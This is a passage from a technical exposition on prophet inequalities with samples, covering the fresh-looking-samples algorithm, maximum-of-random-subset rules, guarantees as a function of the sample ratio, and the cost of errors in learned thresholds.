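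Correa and colleagues show with the exponential distribution that the guarantee is no better than 1/2 in the limit. If the rewards are exponential with mean 1, the largest of m draws averages H_m = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, which grows like ln m. Even if the gambler always stopped at the last position, her accepted reward would be the largest of 2n-1 draws and would average less than H_n + ln 2. Her advantage over the prophet when she stops is thus at most 0.69, while the prophet's average H_n grows without bound. Her share of the prophet's average is at most

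n/(2n-1) · (1 + 0.69/H_n),

which tends to 1/2. It does so slowly: her exact share is 57% for ten rewards, 53% for a hundred and still 51% for a million. Keeping the last reward when nothing has passed doesn't help in the limit. She then stops before the last position with probability exactly 1/2, and the last reward adds only 1/2 to her average.

In the 2018 version of their paper, Correa and colleagues also claim that no fixed threshold can beat 1/2, even if the gambler knows the distribution. This is false for continuous distributions, where the fixed threshold in the proof of 1-1/e needs no coin. In their example, each reward is worth n or 1, so the difficulty comes from ties, and flipping a coin to decide whether to accept a tied reward removes it. The journal version, *Prophet Inequalities for Independent and Identically Distributed Random Variables* (Correa, Dütting and colleagues,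 2021), omits the claim. The gambler's loss comes from the randomness of T, which gives the right chance of acceptance only on average.

### Replacing values after each rejection

If the gambler had n(n-1) samples, she could split them into n batches of n-1 and use the largest value in a new batch as the threshold for each reward. Each reward she reached would exceed its threshold with probability 1/n, regardless of what happened earlier, so she would stop with probability 1-(1-1/n)^n, which is at least 1-1/e. An accepted reward would be the largest of n independent draws, so it would average E[M]. Her expected reward would therefore be at least (1-1/e)E[M], but for n = 100 this method needs 9,900 samples.

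Correa and colleagues obtain the same guarantee from a single batch of n-1 samples, which is 99 for n = 100. They call their algorithm "fresh looking samples". The gambler proceeds as follows:

1. She starts with the set of n-1 samples.
2. When a reward arrives, she compares it with the largest value in the set. If the reward is larger, she accepts it and the game ends.
3. Otherwise she adds the rejected reward to the set, which now holds n values.
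4. She deletes one of the n values uniformly at random and returns to step 2 for the next reward.

The threshold never rises, because a rejected reward is always smaller than the largest value in the set. It falls only when the gambler happens to delete that largest value, which happens with probability 1/n after each rejection and less than once per play on average.

For example, suppose n = 3, the samples are 4 and 9, and the rewards arrive in the order 6, 7, 8. With a fixed threshold of 9, the gambler accepts nothing. With fresh-looking samples, she also rejects the 6, but then adds it to the set and deletes 4, 6 or 9 with equal probability. If she deletes the 9, the threshold falls to 6 and she accepts the 7. Otherwise the threshold is still 9, so she rejects the 7, adds it to the set, and again deletes the 9 with probability 1/3. If she does, the threshold falls to 7 and she accepts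 the 8. She gets the 7 with probability 1/3, the 8 with probability 2/9 and nothing with probability 4/9, for an average of about 4.11.

Lowering the threshold can also leave her with a smaller reward. If the third reward is 12 instead of 8, she always gets the 12 with the fixed threshold. With fresh-looking samples, she takes the 7 one time in three and averages 10.33.

### Why the set stays representative

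The gambler adds only rejected rewards to her set, and these tend to be small. But she is more likely to reject a reward when the values already in her set are large, which creates an opposite bias. Suppose n = 3 and all values are uniform between 0 and 1. If she rejects the first reward, it averages 0.375 instead of 0.5, but the two samples already in the set average 0.5625 each, so the mean of all three is still 0.5.

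The two biases cancel exactly for every distribution. To prove this, we show by induction that whenever the gambler reaches a reward, the values in her set behave like n-1 fresh draws. At the first reward they are fresh draws. Suppose the claim holds when she reaches X_i. Since X_i is a new draw, independent of everything before it, the set and X_i together behave like n fresh draws. If we list these n values without marking which one is the reward, each is equally likely to be the reward. The gambler accepts exactly when the reward is the largest, so she accepts with probability 1/n, whatever the values are.

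Her decision is therefore independent of the unmarked list, so if she rejects X_i, the list still consists of n independent draws. Deleting one at random leaves n-1 independent draws for the next reward.

The list must not mark which values are rejected rewards, because the n values together are typical draws but a rejected reward on its own is not. In a student exposition, *Prophet Inequalities for I.I.D. Random Variables with Linear Samples*, Feng and Yu (2021) justify a similar step by saying that the probability of rejecting a reward doesn't depend on its value. The probability does depend on the value, as the average of 0.375 shows.

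For the same reason, the gambler must ignore where the values came from when she chooses which one to delete. If she always deleted the reward she had just rejected, she would be using the fixed threshold again. Her set would always keep the largest of the n values, and the longer she went without accepting a reward, the higher the set's maximum would tend to be.

The gambler accepts each reward she reaches with probability 1/n, so she reaches position i with probability (1-1/n)^(i-1). As Correa and colleagues express it, the events that X_i exceeds its threshold would be independent for different i if she kept comparing and deleting after an acceptance.

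A reward that she accepts is the largest of n independent draws. Being the largest depends only on the reward's rank among them, which is independent of the unmarked list, so the accepted reward averages exactly E[M] at every position. Adding up over all positions gives

Σ from i = 1 to n of (1-1/n)^(i-1) · (1/n) · E[M] = (1-(1-1/n)^n) · E[M].

This is an equality, so the gambler earns the same share of the prophet's average on every distribution. In the game with three rewards worth 0, 6 or 12, she earns 7.04 on average if she has two samples and breaks ties at random, compared with 6 with no samples and 6.24 with the fixed largest sample. A gambler who knows the distribution earns 8.44 with a fixed threshold because she can accept only a 12, whereas with fresh-looking samples the average accepted reward is 10 and can't be higher.

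### Why a fixed sample maximum stops less often

The table compares the two ways of using n-1 samples. With fresh-looking samples, the gambler's share of the prophet's average equals the probability that she stops. With the fixed threshold, her share can be higher than that probability. The last column gives her share for exponential rewards.

| Number of rewards n | Stopping probability, fixed largest sample | Stopping probability, fresh-looking samples | Share with fixed largest sample, exponential rewards |
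|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.704 | 0.647 |
| 10 | 0.526 | 0.651 | 0.572 |
| 100 | 0.503 | 0.634 | 0.532 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.632 | 0.500 |

In both cases the gambler accepts the first reward with probability 1/n, but a gambler with a fixed threshold then keeps that threshold for the whole game. It is too high if one sample happens to be very large and too low if all the samples happen to be small, and these two errors don't balance out.

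The level of a threshold is the average number of rewards that exceed it. For large n, the level of the largest sample is random, with mean 1, and exceeds any given q with probability e^(-q). At level q, the gambler stops with probability close to 1 - e^(-q). Raising the level above 1 adds less to this probability than lowering the level by the same amount takes away. For example, the probability is 39% at level 0.5 and 78% at level 1.5, which average to 59%, less than the 63% at level 1. Averaged over the random level of the largest sample, the stopping probability is only 1/2.

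The same point holds exactly for every n. Let F(T) be the probability that a single reward does not exceed T. With a fixed threshold, the probability that the gambler never stops is E[F(T)^n], which equals (n-1)/(2n-1). If she drew a completely new batch of samples for every reward, it would be (E[F(T)])^n, or (1-1/n)^n. This is smaller because the variation in T averages out over n separate draws, whereas a fixed threshold applies one draw to all n rewards. With fresh-looking samples, successive thresholds are usually the same, but the proof shows that the acceptance events are still independent, so the gambler gets the smaller probability without the extra samples.

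With a fixed threshold T, the gambler also becomes less likely to accept the next reward as she rejects more of them, because each rejection makes it more likely that T is too high. If she has already rejected i-1 rewards, then T is the largest of n+i-2 draws, and she accepts the next reward with probability only 1/(n+i-1). This probability falls from 1/n at the first reward to 1/(2n-1) at the last. Random deletion lowers the threshold just often enough to keep the probability at 1/n.

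### Drawing a new subset for each reward

In a second method for producing sets that behave like fresh draws, the gambler keeps all the values she has seen. Before reward i, these are the n-1 samples and the i-1 rejected rewards. She draws a new random subset of n-1 of them for each reward X_i and uses the subset's largest value as the threshold. Correa and colleagues mention this method in 2018, and the journal version makes it the main algorithm.

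The guarantee is again exactly 1-(1-1/n)^n, and the proof is nearly the same. If all n+i-2 values seen before X_i behave like fresh draws, then the subset and X_i together are a random selection of n values from the n+i-1 seen so far, including X_i. X_i is equally likely to be any of the n selected values, so it is the largest of them with probability 1/n, whatever those n+i-1 values are. A rejection therefore doesn't change the distribution of the unmarked collection of n+i-1 values.

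The journal proof is slightly inaccurate here. In it, the gambler stops when X_i is the largest of everything seen so far, which would have probability 1/(n+i-1), but she only needs X_i to be larger than every value in the subset. The 2020 paper by Correa and colleagues gives a correct argument based on ranks that works for subsets of any size.

Because she draws each subset afresh, the gambler can replace the drawing by a coin with the right bias. If X_i is the largest value so far, she accepts it for certain. If exactly one earlier value is larger, she accepts X_i when that value is missing from the subset, which has probability

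(i-1)/(n+i-2).

For n = 100, this is 0 at the first reward, about 1/3 at reward 51, and 1/2 at the last reward. If two earlier values are larger than the last reward, she accepts it with probability close to 1/4. She becomes more willing to take the second or third best as the sequence goes on, much as she did when she aimed for the k largest rewards without samples. In both versions she uses only comparisons between values, not their sizes.

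The versions guarantee the same ratio but differ in practice. With deletion, the gambler stores at most n values at a time and her threshold never rises. If she instead draws a new subset for each reward, she must remember every value, and her threshold can rise again. Suppose the samples are again 4 and 9, but the rewards are 6, 5 and 8. If the subset for the second reward leaves out the 9, her threshold falls to 6 and she rejects the 5. If the subset for the third reward includes the 9, her threshold goes back up to 9. A seller who wants prices that never increase would choose deletion.

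### Why starting at 1/n limits the gambler

Both versions give the gambler the same chance of stopping at each reward she reaches, and the three-valued instance shows that no such rule can guarantee more than 1-1/e. A gambler who knows the distribution can exceed this limit by accepting lower rewards towards the end. The same change might also help a gambler with n-1 samples.

Proposition 4.4 in the 2018 paper by Correa and colleagues shows that it isn't enough. It covers every rule with n-1 samples that has two natural properties:

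- the gambler accepts the first reward if it exceeds all the samples;
- her chance of stopping at a reward, given that she has reached it, never decreases from one reward to the next.

For every δ > 0, there is a number n and a distribution for which no such rule earns more than a fraction 1-1/e + δ of the prophet's average reward. The gambler may use the sizes of the rewards in any way, as long as the two properties hold.

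The proof needs only a rare large reward. In the journal version by Correa and colleagues, each reward is a random amount between 0 and a small ε, and with probability 1/n² it is larger by 1. At least one of the n rewards gets this extra 1 with probability close to 1/n. If ε is small enough, the prophet therefore earns about 1/n on average, almost all of it from these large rewards.

The first reward exceeds all n-1 samples with probability 1/n, so the first property makes the gambler stop there with at least that probability. By the second property, she also stops with probability at least 1/n at every later reward she reaches. She therefore reaches position i with probability at most (1-1/n)^(i-1). Whether X_i is a jackpot is independent of whether she reaches it. Her average is at most

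Σ from i = 1 to n of (1-1/n)^(i-1) / n² + ε = (1/n) · (1-(1-1/n)^n) + ε.

Dividing the upper bound on the gambler's average earnings by the prophet's average gives a ratio that tends to 1-1/e as ε shrinks and n grows. For n = 100 and negligible ε, the gambler earns at most 0.00634 on average and the prophet earns 0.00995, so the ratio is at most 63.7%.

A gambler who knew this distribution would wait for a jackpot and earn almost as much as the prophet. The two properties prevent this because they make her accept some worthless rewards early, so she stops before the jackpot arrives in about 37% of the plays that have one.

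Using the largest sample as a fixed threshold does better on this instance because it doesn't have the second property. The gambler reaches a jackpot at position k if the largest of the n-1 samples and the k-1 earlier rewards is a sample, which has probability (n-1)/(n+k-2). Averaged over all positions, this tends to ln 2, so she gets about 69% of the jackpots. Her growing reluctance to stop hurts her with exponential rewards but helps her here, where she should wait. With fresh-looking samples she gets 63% on both instances.

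The rule that guarantees 0.745 for a known distribution is far more selective at the start. Correa and colleagues point out that it accepts the first reward with probability of the order of 1/n². A gambler with n-1 samples can't locate a threshold that high, since only about one draw in n² exceeds it. She can still be more selective than the proposition allows, by rejecting some first rewards that beat every sample or by raising her standards for part of the game. Any rule that guarantees more than 1-1/e with about n samples has to do one or the other, including the rule in the 2020 paper by Correa and colleagues, which guarantees about 0.649.

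## How does the guarantee grow as samples are added?

With no samples, the gambler can guarantee 1/e of the prophet's average, and with n-1 samples she can guarantee 1-1/e. She might instead have n/3 samples or 4n, so we want to know the best guarantee with βn samples for every β. For long sequences, researchers know it exactly up to β = 1/(e-1), about 0.58. Above that point, there is a small gap between the guarantees of the best known rules and the best known upper bounds.

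### Samples as a free exploration phase

Without samples, the gambler skips the first 37% of the rewards to learn from them. She can learn from samples without passing up any rewards, so having them lets her skip fewer. With βn samples and n rewards, there are (1+β)n draws in total, and she skips rewards until the samples and skipped rewards make up a fraction 1/e of that total. She then accepts the first reward larger than every sample and earlier reward. For example, with 100 rewards and 30 samples, 1/e of the 130 draws is about 48, so she skips 18 rewards, while with 58 samples she skips none.

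The 2020 paper by Correa and colleagues proves that this rule guarantees (1+β)/e for long sequences. The calculation is the one for the secretary rule, with the samples counted as earlier draws. Let a again be the probability that the prophet gets less than some amount x, and let s be the number of draws so far divided by n. The gambler's chance of getting at least x, divided by the prophet's, is

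((1+β)/e) · ∫ from (1+β)/e to 1+β of (1 - a^s) / ((1 - a)·s²) ds.

The integral decreases as a grows and tends to 1 as a tends to 1, so her share is smallest for amounts that the prophet hardly ever gets, where it equals (1+β)/e. For amounts that the prophet almost always gets, her share is 1-1/e whatever β is. The samples therefore raise her share of rare, huge rewards, from 0.368 with no samples to 0.582 with 0.58n. They don't make her stop more often, and she still ends with nothing in 37% of plays.

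No rule can do better in this range, because (1+β)/e is also the upper bound that follows from the impossibility result without samples.

### The limit beyond 0.58n samples

When β exceeds 1/(e-1), the samples make up more than 1/e of all draws, and a stricter limit on the guarantee applies. Correa and colleagues (2018) derive this limit from the distribution with one rare jackpot, where only the jackpot matters and the gambler can only compare values.

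Suppose the jackpot appears once among the (1+β)n draws. If the gambler starts accepting new bests after a fraction x of all draws, she takes the jackpot with probability x·ln(1/x), as in the secretary problem. She can't start before the samples end, so x is at least β/(1+β). The jackpot is a reward and not a sample with probability 1/(1+β), and only then does the prophet get it. Her share of the prophet's average is therefore

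(1+β) · x·ln(1/x).

If β/(1+β) is below 1/e, she chooses x = 1/e and gets (1+β)/e. Otherwise x = 1/e is no longer available. Since x·ln(1/x) falls as x rises above 1/e, she should start at once, with x = β/(1+β). The limit becomes

-β · ln(β/(1+β)).

At β = 1 this upper bound is ln 2, about 0.693, so no algorithm with one sample per reward can guarantee the 0.745 that is possible with a known distribution. The bound reaches 0.745 at about β = 1.33 and adds no further restriction for larger β.

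The upper bound equals 1-1/e when β is about 0.738, so a gambler facing a long sequence needs at least about 0.74n samples to guarantee 1-1/e. The algorithm with fresh-looking samples uses n-1, so at most about a quarter of its samples are unnecessary.

### Choosing the size of the subset

Accepting only new bests is the right response to a rare jackpot, but with many samples it makes the gambler stop too rarely. At β = 1 she would stop in only half of all plays. With fresh-looking samples she always compares a reward with the largest of n-1 random earlier values, so she stops more often but misses some jackpots. The 2020 paper by Correa and colleagues studies intermediate rules, called maximum-of-random-subset rules, in which the number of values in the comparison can change from one reward to the next.

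The argument for subsets of n-1 values works for subsets of any size. If the gambler sets her threshold to the largest of r-1 random earlier values, she accepts the reward with probability 1/r, and an accepted reward has the same expected value as the largest of r draws. With a larger subset, she therefore accepts less often, but the rewards she accepts are larger on average. An average of n/r of the n rewards exceed the threshold.

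Three subset sizes are enough to beat 1-1/e. With n samples, the gambler sets r = n for the first third of the rewards, 4n/3 for the second third and 2n/3 for the last. Her chance of accepting each reward she reaches is 1/n at first, then 3/(4n), then 3/(2n). This rule guarantees about 0.637. She is more selective in the middle third, which is one of the two ways around the limit of 1-1/e. She would like to be this selective from the start, but r = 4n/3 requires 4n/3 values, and she has that many only after seeing n/3 rewards.

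To find the best sizes, let r = g(y)·n at position yn. For long sequences, the gambler's chance of getting at least some amount x, divided by the prophet's, is

R(a) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of exp(-∫ from 0 to y of dz/g(z)) · (1/g(y)) · (1 - a^g(y))/(1 - a) dy,

where a is again the probability that the prophet gets less than x. The exponential is her chance of reaching position yn, 1/g(y) is the rate at which she stops there, and the last factor compares the largest of g(y)·n draws with the largest of n. With g = 1 throughout, R(a) equals 1-1/e for every a.

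An average reward is the integral over x of the chance of getting at least x. So if R(a) is at least α for every a, the gambler earns at least α times the prophet's average on every distribution. The ratio of their averages equals the smallest value of R(a) when each reward is 0 or 1 and all n are 0 with probability a, where a is the value that minimizes R(a). The competitive ratio of any such rule is therefore the minimum of R(a) over a between 0 and 1.

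Correa and colleagues then maximize this minimum over all functions g, using the calculus of variations. With unlimited samples the best choice is

g(y) = 1.443 · √(1-y),

which guarantees about 0.653. For n = 100, the gambler compares the first reward with about 144 values, the one halfway with about 102 and the 90th with about 46. The size only falls, so she never needs more than 1.443n samples, and further samples are useless to her under rules of this kind.

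The minimum occurs at a = 0.383. On the 0-or-1 distribution with this a, no maximum-of-random-subset rule earns more than 0.653. A gambler who knew the distribution would accept the first 1 and match the prophet. So the limit of 0.653 comes from the restricted form of the rule, and other rules can exceed it.

With fewer than 1.443n samples, the gambler can't make the first subsets as large as she would like. Correa and colleagues conjecture that her best strategy is then to start by comparing each reward with everything she has seen, and later to shrink the subset in proportion to √(1-y). With n samples, the first stage lasts for about 32% of the rewards and the guarantee is about 0.649. With 0.8n samples, it lasts for about 55% and the guarantee is 0.634, which is still above 1-1/e. The number of samples she needs for 1-1/e therefore lies between 0.74n and 0.8n.

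### Running the rule in small memory

These rules seem to require the gambler to remember every value, because any of them may enter a later subset. An online seller with a very large number of past transactions might be unable to store them all. Correa and colleagues show that she can run the rules in a single pass over the data, with memory that grows only like ln n, if she accepts an arbitrarily small loss ε in the guarantee.

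First, she doesn't need a new threshold for each reward. Suppose she sets her threshold to the largest of 100 values and then rejects ten rewards. All ten were below the threshold, so it is also the largest of the 110 values combined. Keeping a threshold is therefore the same as enlarging the subset by one value per rejected reward. If she renews the threshold at enough positions, fixed in advance, the subset size stays close to its target. The number of renewals depends on ε but not on n.

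Second, she can find the largest value of a random subset without storing the subset. If she needs s more values and t remain, she includes the next one with probability s/t and remembers only the largest included so far. For example, to choose two values out of five, she includes the first with probability 2/5, and the second with probability 1/4 if she included the first and 2/4 if she didn't. This makes every pair equally likely. With a million samples, a million rewards and a hundred renewals, she keeps a hundred running maxima and their counters instead of up to two million values.

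Known rules that approach a guarantee of 0.745 instead estimate quantiles from the samples, which appears to take much more memory. Correa and colleagues left open whether a small-memory rule can match that guarantee.

### Arbitrary values in random order

All the rules in this section only compare values, and their success depends more on the random order of the values than on their distribution. *Competitive Analysis with a Sample and the Secretary Problem* (Kaplan, Naori and Raz, 2019) drops the distribution. Instead, an adversary picks (1+β)n values. A random βn of them become samples, and the rest arrive as rewards in random order. The prophet's average is the largest reward averaged over all ways of splitting the values into samples and rewards.

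Any guarantee in this game also holds for i.i.d. rewards, since i.i.d. draws are already in random order. The converse fails because the adversary can fix the number of large values, which varies in independent draws.

Their rule has three phases. The gambler skips some rewards, then accepts a new best until she has seen n values in all, and from then on compares each reward with the largest of n-1 random earlier values. For β up to about 0.567 it guarantees

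e^(-e^(-β)),

and for larger β up to 1 it guarantees β·(1 - ln β - e^(-β)), with no skipping at all. The second expression reaches 1-1/e at β = 1, and the guarantee stays there. At β = 0.5 the rule guarantees 0.545, while the best possible value is 0.552. The small loss arises in the third phase, where the gambler sometimes settles for a reward that isn't the best so far and misses a jackpot later on.

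Kaplan and colleagues also considered an adversary who chooses the order of the rewards. With h < n samples, the best possible ratio is then h/(n+h-1), which rises to 1/2 at n-1 samples. More samples don't help in the limit. For long sequences, a rule that guarantees c against every order can guarantee at most 1-c in random order, so a seller who insists on 1/2 whatever the order must give up the higher guarantees of this section. With n(n-1) samples and a separate batch for each reward, she can guarantee 1/e against every order and 1-1/e in random order.

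### The best waiting times

Correa, Cristi and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Driven Optimal Stopping*, found the best rule for a slightly different version of the random-order game, in which each of N values independently becomes a sample with probability p and a reward otherwise. On average there are pN samples and (1-p)N rewards, so β samples per reward corresponds to p = β/(1+β), and one sample per reward corresponds to p = 1/2. For long sequences, the best ratio is the same as when the number of samples is fixed.

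Each value gets a random arrival time between 0 and 1, and the values that arrive before time p are the samples. The best rule sets times t_1 ≤ t_2 ≤ t_3 ≤ …, and from time t_i the gambler accepts any reward that is among the i best values so far, including the samples. Her standard therefore relaxes step by step, as it did when she aimed for the k largest rewards.

To compute her guarantee, it is enough to consider adversaries who make the k largest values equal to 1 and all others 0. The prophet then earns 1 unless all k are samples, so he averages 1 - p^k. The ratio is the minimum over k of

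P(the gambler takes one of the k largest values) / (1 - p^k),

and the best times make this minimum as large as possible. For p up to 1/e, the gambler should never relax her standard, and the result is 1/(e(1-p)), which is (1+β)/e again. The same value is thus optimal for i.i.d. rewards and for arbitrary values in random order.

At p = 1/2 the best ratio is about 0.671. During the first 67% of the rewards, the gambler accepts only a reward that is the best so far. She also accepts the second best so far after 67%, the third best after 81%, the fourth best after 88% and the fifth best after 91%. She stops in about 67% of plays and takes about 67% of rare jackpots. Accepting only the best so far throughout would raise her share of jackpots to 69% but lower her chance of stopping to 50%.

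*The Secretary Problem with Independent Sampling* (Correa, Cristi and colleagues, 2020) uses the same sampling model, but the gambler succeeds only if she takes the largest reward. Her best success probability rises from 1/e to about 0.58 as p tends to 1. The guarantee based on the reward's value tends to 0.745, which is higher because smaller rewards also count.

For large p, the 2023 paper gives an explicit list of times whose guarantee α solves a single equation. Solving it numerically gives about 0.70 for four samples per reward and 0.725 for nine. The paper also proves that the guarantee is at least 0.745·p for every p. This bound is weaker at these ratios, but it shows how the guarantee approaches 0.745 as p approaches 1.

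The table gives the guarantees for long i.i.d. sequences. At β = 0.8, the entry in the last column comes from a rule that adds the second best after 76% of the rewards and the third best after 88%. Choosing the best times may give a slightly higher guarantee.

| Sample ratio β | Upper bound for any rule | Three-phase rule | Maximum of a random subset | Best waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 | – | 0.368 |
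| 0.25 | 0.460 | 0.459 | – | 0.460 |
| 0.5 | 0.552 | 0.545 | – | 0.552 |
| 0.58 | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| 0.8 | 0.649 | 0.619 | 0.634 | at least 0.639 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.632 | 0.649 | 0.671 |
| 1.44 | 0.745 | 0.632 | 0.653 | at least 0.671 |
| 4 | 0.745 | 0.632 | 0.653 | at least 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.745 | 0.632 | 0.653 | at least 0.725 |

Having half as many samples as rewards, rather than none, adds 18 percentage points to the guarantee, and increasing that to one sample per reward adds about 12 more. With the known rules, going from one sample per reward to nine adds only another five or six points.

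### The gap at one sample per reward

For i.i.d. rewards and β = 1, the best guarantee is between 0.671 and 0.693. The waiting times are optimal against an adversary who can choose any set of values, but i.i.d. rewards restrict the adversary, so a rule designed for them might earn more. The upper bound could also be too high. It comes from a distribution on which only the jackpot matters, so the gambler loses nothing by stopping too rarely. A distribution on which stopping too rarely and stopping too often both reduce the gambler's reward might lower the bound.

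The gap still appears to be open. *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares guarantees under different kinds of limited information, and in October 2026 it still listed 0.671 for one sample per reward. Its own result is that a gambler who has no samples but knows n and the prophet's average E[M] can guarantee 0.7419. She accepts the first reward above a threshold that starts at a fixed fraction of E[M] and falls to zero by the end. In the worst case, knowing E[M] is therefore more useful to her than having n samples, from which no rule can guarantee more than 0.693.

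## How much does an error in the learned threshold cost?

A gambler with many samples per reward can estimate the thresholds she would use if she knew the distribution, and then play as if her estimates were exact. Because they never are, she needs to know how much an error reduces her expected reward. For a single fixed threshold, a short calculation gives the answer and the units in which to measure the error.

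### A fixed threshold at the wrong level

Suppose the gambler aims for level 1 but her threshold t has level q instead, so each reward exceeds t with probability q/n. She stops with probability 1 - (1 - q/n)^n, which is at least 1 - e^(-q). Let S = n·E[(X - t)^+] be the average total surplus above t in one play. Dividing the average surplus per reward, S/n, by the probability q/n shows that an accepted reward is worth t + S/q on average. For any t, the prophet's average is at most t + S.

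If q is at most 1, then S/q is at least S, so an accepted reward is worth at least E[M] on average. The gambler loses only by stopping too rarely, and she earns at least

(1 - e^(-q)) · E[M].

If q is above 1, she stops more often, but t + S/q may be less than t + S. It is still at least (t + S)/q, so she earns at least

((1 - e^(-q))/q) · E[M].

| Level q | Stopping probability | Least value on stopping, as a share of E[M] | Guarantee |
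|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 1 | 0.393 |
| 0.8 | 0.551 | 1 | 0.551 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 1.25 | 0.713 | 0.8 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.5 | 0.432 |

Two distributions show that neither bound can be improved for long sequences. Li, Wu and Wu (2022) use the same distributions in *Prophet Inequality on I.I.D. Distributions* to find the limits of their own rule. In the first, all rewards are nearly equal, so the gambler's share is her stopping probability. In the second, jackpots are rare, and she gets the jackpot only if she has not already stopped at a worthless reward. The probability that she has not is (1 - e^(-q))/q.

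The wrong level may even help on a particular distribution. In the game with three rewards worth 0, 6 or 12, a gambler who accepts any 6 or 12 (q = 2) earns 8.67 on average, compared with 8.44 at q = 1.

Near q = 1, a relative error of 1% in q lowers the guarantee by at most 0.37 percentage points if the threshold is too high and 0.26 points if it is too low. The effect of an error in dollars depends on the distribution. Suppose 100 customers have valuations spread uniformly between $99 and $101. The price at q = 1 is $100.98, and a seller who asks two cents more never sells. If valuations are instead exponential with a mean of $100, the right price is about $460, and a two-cent error changes q by only 0.02%. The gambler should therefore control the error in q, and samples let her do this without knowing the scale of the rewards.

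### Letting the samples choose the level

A threshold learned from samples has a random level. Suppose the gambler has rn samples and uses the r-th largest as a fixed threshold. This is the natural estimate of the level-1 threshold, which r samples exceed on average.

She never stops exactly when the r largest of all (r+1)n draws are samples. For large n, each of those r draws is a sample with probability r/(r+1), almost independently of the others. Her stopping probability therefore tends to

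1 - (1 + 1/r)^(-r).

| Samples per reward r | Stopping probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.598 |
| 10 | 0.614 |
| 100 | 0.630 |

The competitive ratio depends on the value of the accepted reward as well as the probability of stopping. A gambler who always accepts the first reward is certain to stop, but when large rewards are rare she earns only 1/n of the prophet's average. Small samples push q above 1, where the expected reward, given that the gambler stops, can fall below E[M]. We therefore need to check the average value of an accepted reward over all possible samples.

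When the gambler accepts X_i, every earlier reward was below the threshold. The r+1 largest draws so far are therefore X_i and r samples, and the threshold is the smallest of them. X_i is equally likely to be any of the r largest draws, so its expected value equals the expected mean of the r largest out of at least rn draws. This is at least E[M]. If rn draws are split into r groups of n, the largest value in each group averages E[M], and the r group maxima cannot add up to more than the r largest draws overall.

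The gambler's guarantee is thus at least her stopping probability, and it equals that probability when the rewards are nearly equal. So the table also gives the exact guarantees for long sequences.

With ten samples per reward, the level is typically off by about 32%, yet the guarantee is only two percentage points below 1-1/e. The errors partly offset each other because no distribution makes both a threshold that is too low and one that is too high harmful. A threshold that is too low helps the gambler when rewards are nearly equal, because she stops more often, and one that is too high helps her when very large rewards are rare. The shortfall is about 0.18/r, where r is the number of samples per reward.

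Even so, a fixed threshold set from 100n samples guarantees slightly less than the rule with fresh-looking samples does with n-1. To gain from more data, the gambler must change her threshold during play.

### The schedule behind 0.745

Li and colleagues point out that two numbers limit the guarantee of any rule with preset thresholds: the stopping probability, which matters when rewards are nearly equal, and the chance of reaching a reward, averaged over all positions, which matters when jackpots are rare. With a fixed level q they are 1 - e^(-q) and (1 - e^(-q))/q, so the gambler can raise one only by lowering the other. She can raise both by being strict early, when stopping would make her miss many later rewards, and lenient late.

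Two thresholds already help. Li and colleagues use level 0.707 for the first 62% of the rewards and 1.835 for the rest, which guarantees 0.6786. Both limiting numbers for this pair are also 0.6786, so the analysis is tight. They also prove guarantees of 0.688 for three thresholds, 0.695 for four and 0.700 for five, and show that no pair can guarantee more than 0.7081.

The rule that reaches 0.745 changes its threshold at every reward. Its acceptance probabilities depend on n and the position but not on the distribution. Let q(s) be the level after a fraction s of a long sequence. In the 2018 paper by Correa and colleagues, the schedule appears as a differential equation for y = e^(-q). Written for the level itself, it is

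dq/ds = 1 + q + (β* - 1)·e^q, with q(0) = 0,

where β* is again the reciprocal of 0.745. Solving it numerically gives these levels:

| Share of rewards already seen | Level q | Acceptance probability with n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.14% |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.40% |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.99% |
| 75% | 1.97 | 1.97% |
| 90% | 3.13 | 3.13% |

The gambler passes the level of the fixed threshold almost exactly halfway through.

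To see where the equation comes from, let V(q) be the average total of all rewards above the threshold at level q in one play. For long sequences, the level of the largest reward is exponential with mean 1. Integrating by parts then gives the prophet's average as

E[M] = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of e^(-q)·V(q) dq.

Let R(s) be the probability that the gambler reaches position sn. She earns R(s)·V(q(s))/n there on average, and therefore ∫ R(s)·V(q(s)) ds over the whole sequence. If

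R(s) = α · e^(-q) · dq/ds,

then her integral is exactly α times the prophet's for every distribution. Because she stops at rate q(s), R must also satisfy dR/ds = -q·R. Together with R(0) = 1, these conditions give the differential equation, with β* = 1/α. The level has to rise from zero without limit by the time the sequence ends, which happens only if β* solves the integral equation given earlier for the constant. With a larger α, the level would rise too slowly, and the gambler would miss part of the prophet's average.

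Under this schedule, the gambler stops in 74.5% of plays, and her average chance of reaching a reward is also 74.5%. She earns this share on every distribution, apart from any gain from always taking the last reward. Knowing the distribution perfectly doesn't raise the share, because she uses the distribution only to convert acceptance probabilities into thresholds.

### Why an absolute error of 1/n takes n² samples

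A gambler who has only samples replaces each exact threshold with the sample of matching rank. If she should accept with probability 2%, she uses the value that 2% of her samples exceed.

In 2018, Correa and colleagues controlled the errors with an inequality of Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz. In its modern form, it states that with m samples, the probability that the share of samples above x differs from P(X > x) by more than η for some x is at most

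2·e^(-2mη²).

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all thresholds at once. But an error of η in a probability becomes an error of nη in the level, so keeping the level within b of its target requires η = b/n and a number of samples proportional to n². For n = 100, b = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the inequality requires about 1.8 million samples.

The earliest thresholds, whose acceptance probabilities are on the order of 1/n², would need even more samples, about n⁴. Correa and colleagues avoid this by skipping rewards until the level reaches a small number δ. In the formula for the prophet's average, levels below δ contribute at most a fraction 1 - e^(-δ) of the total, so the gambler loses less than a fraction δ of her expected reward. With δ = 0.1, she skips about the first 7% of the rewards.

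For the remaining rewards, each acceptance probability is off by at most b/n. Over n rewards, the estimated and exact rules therefore make different decisions in at most about a fraction b of plays. Correa and colleagues add that the two rules earn roughly the same when they stop at the same position. This holds only if b is also small compared with δ. On a distribution with rare jackpots, a threshold at level 0.2 yields half as much per accepted reward as one at level 0.1, although the two acceptance probabilities differ by only 0.1/n. The proof therefore requires a small relative error in each acceptance probability.

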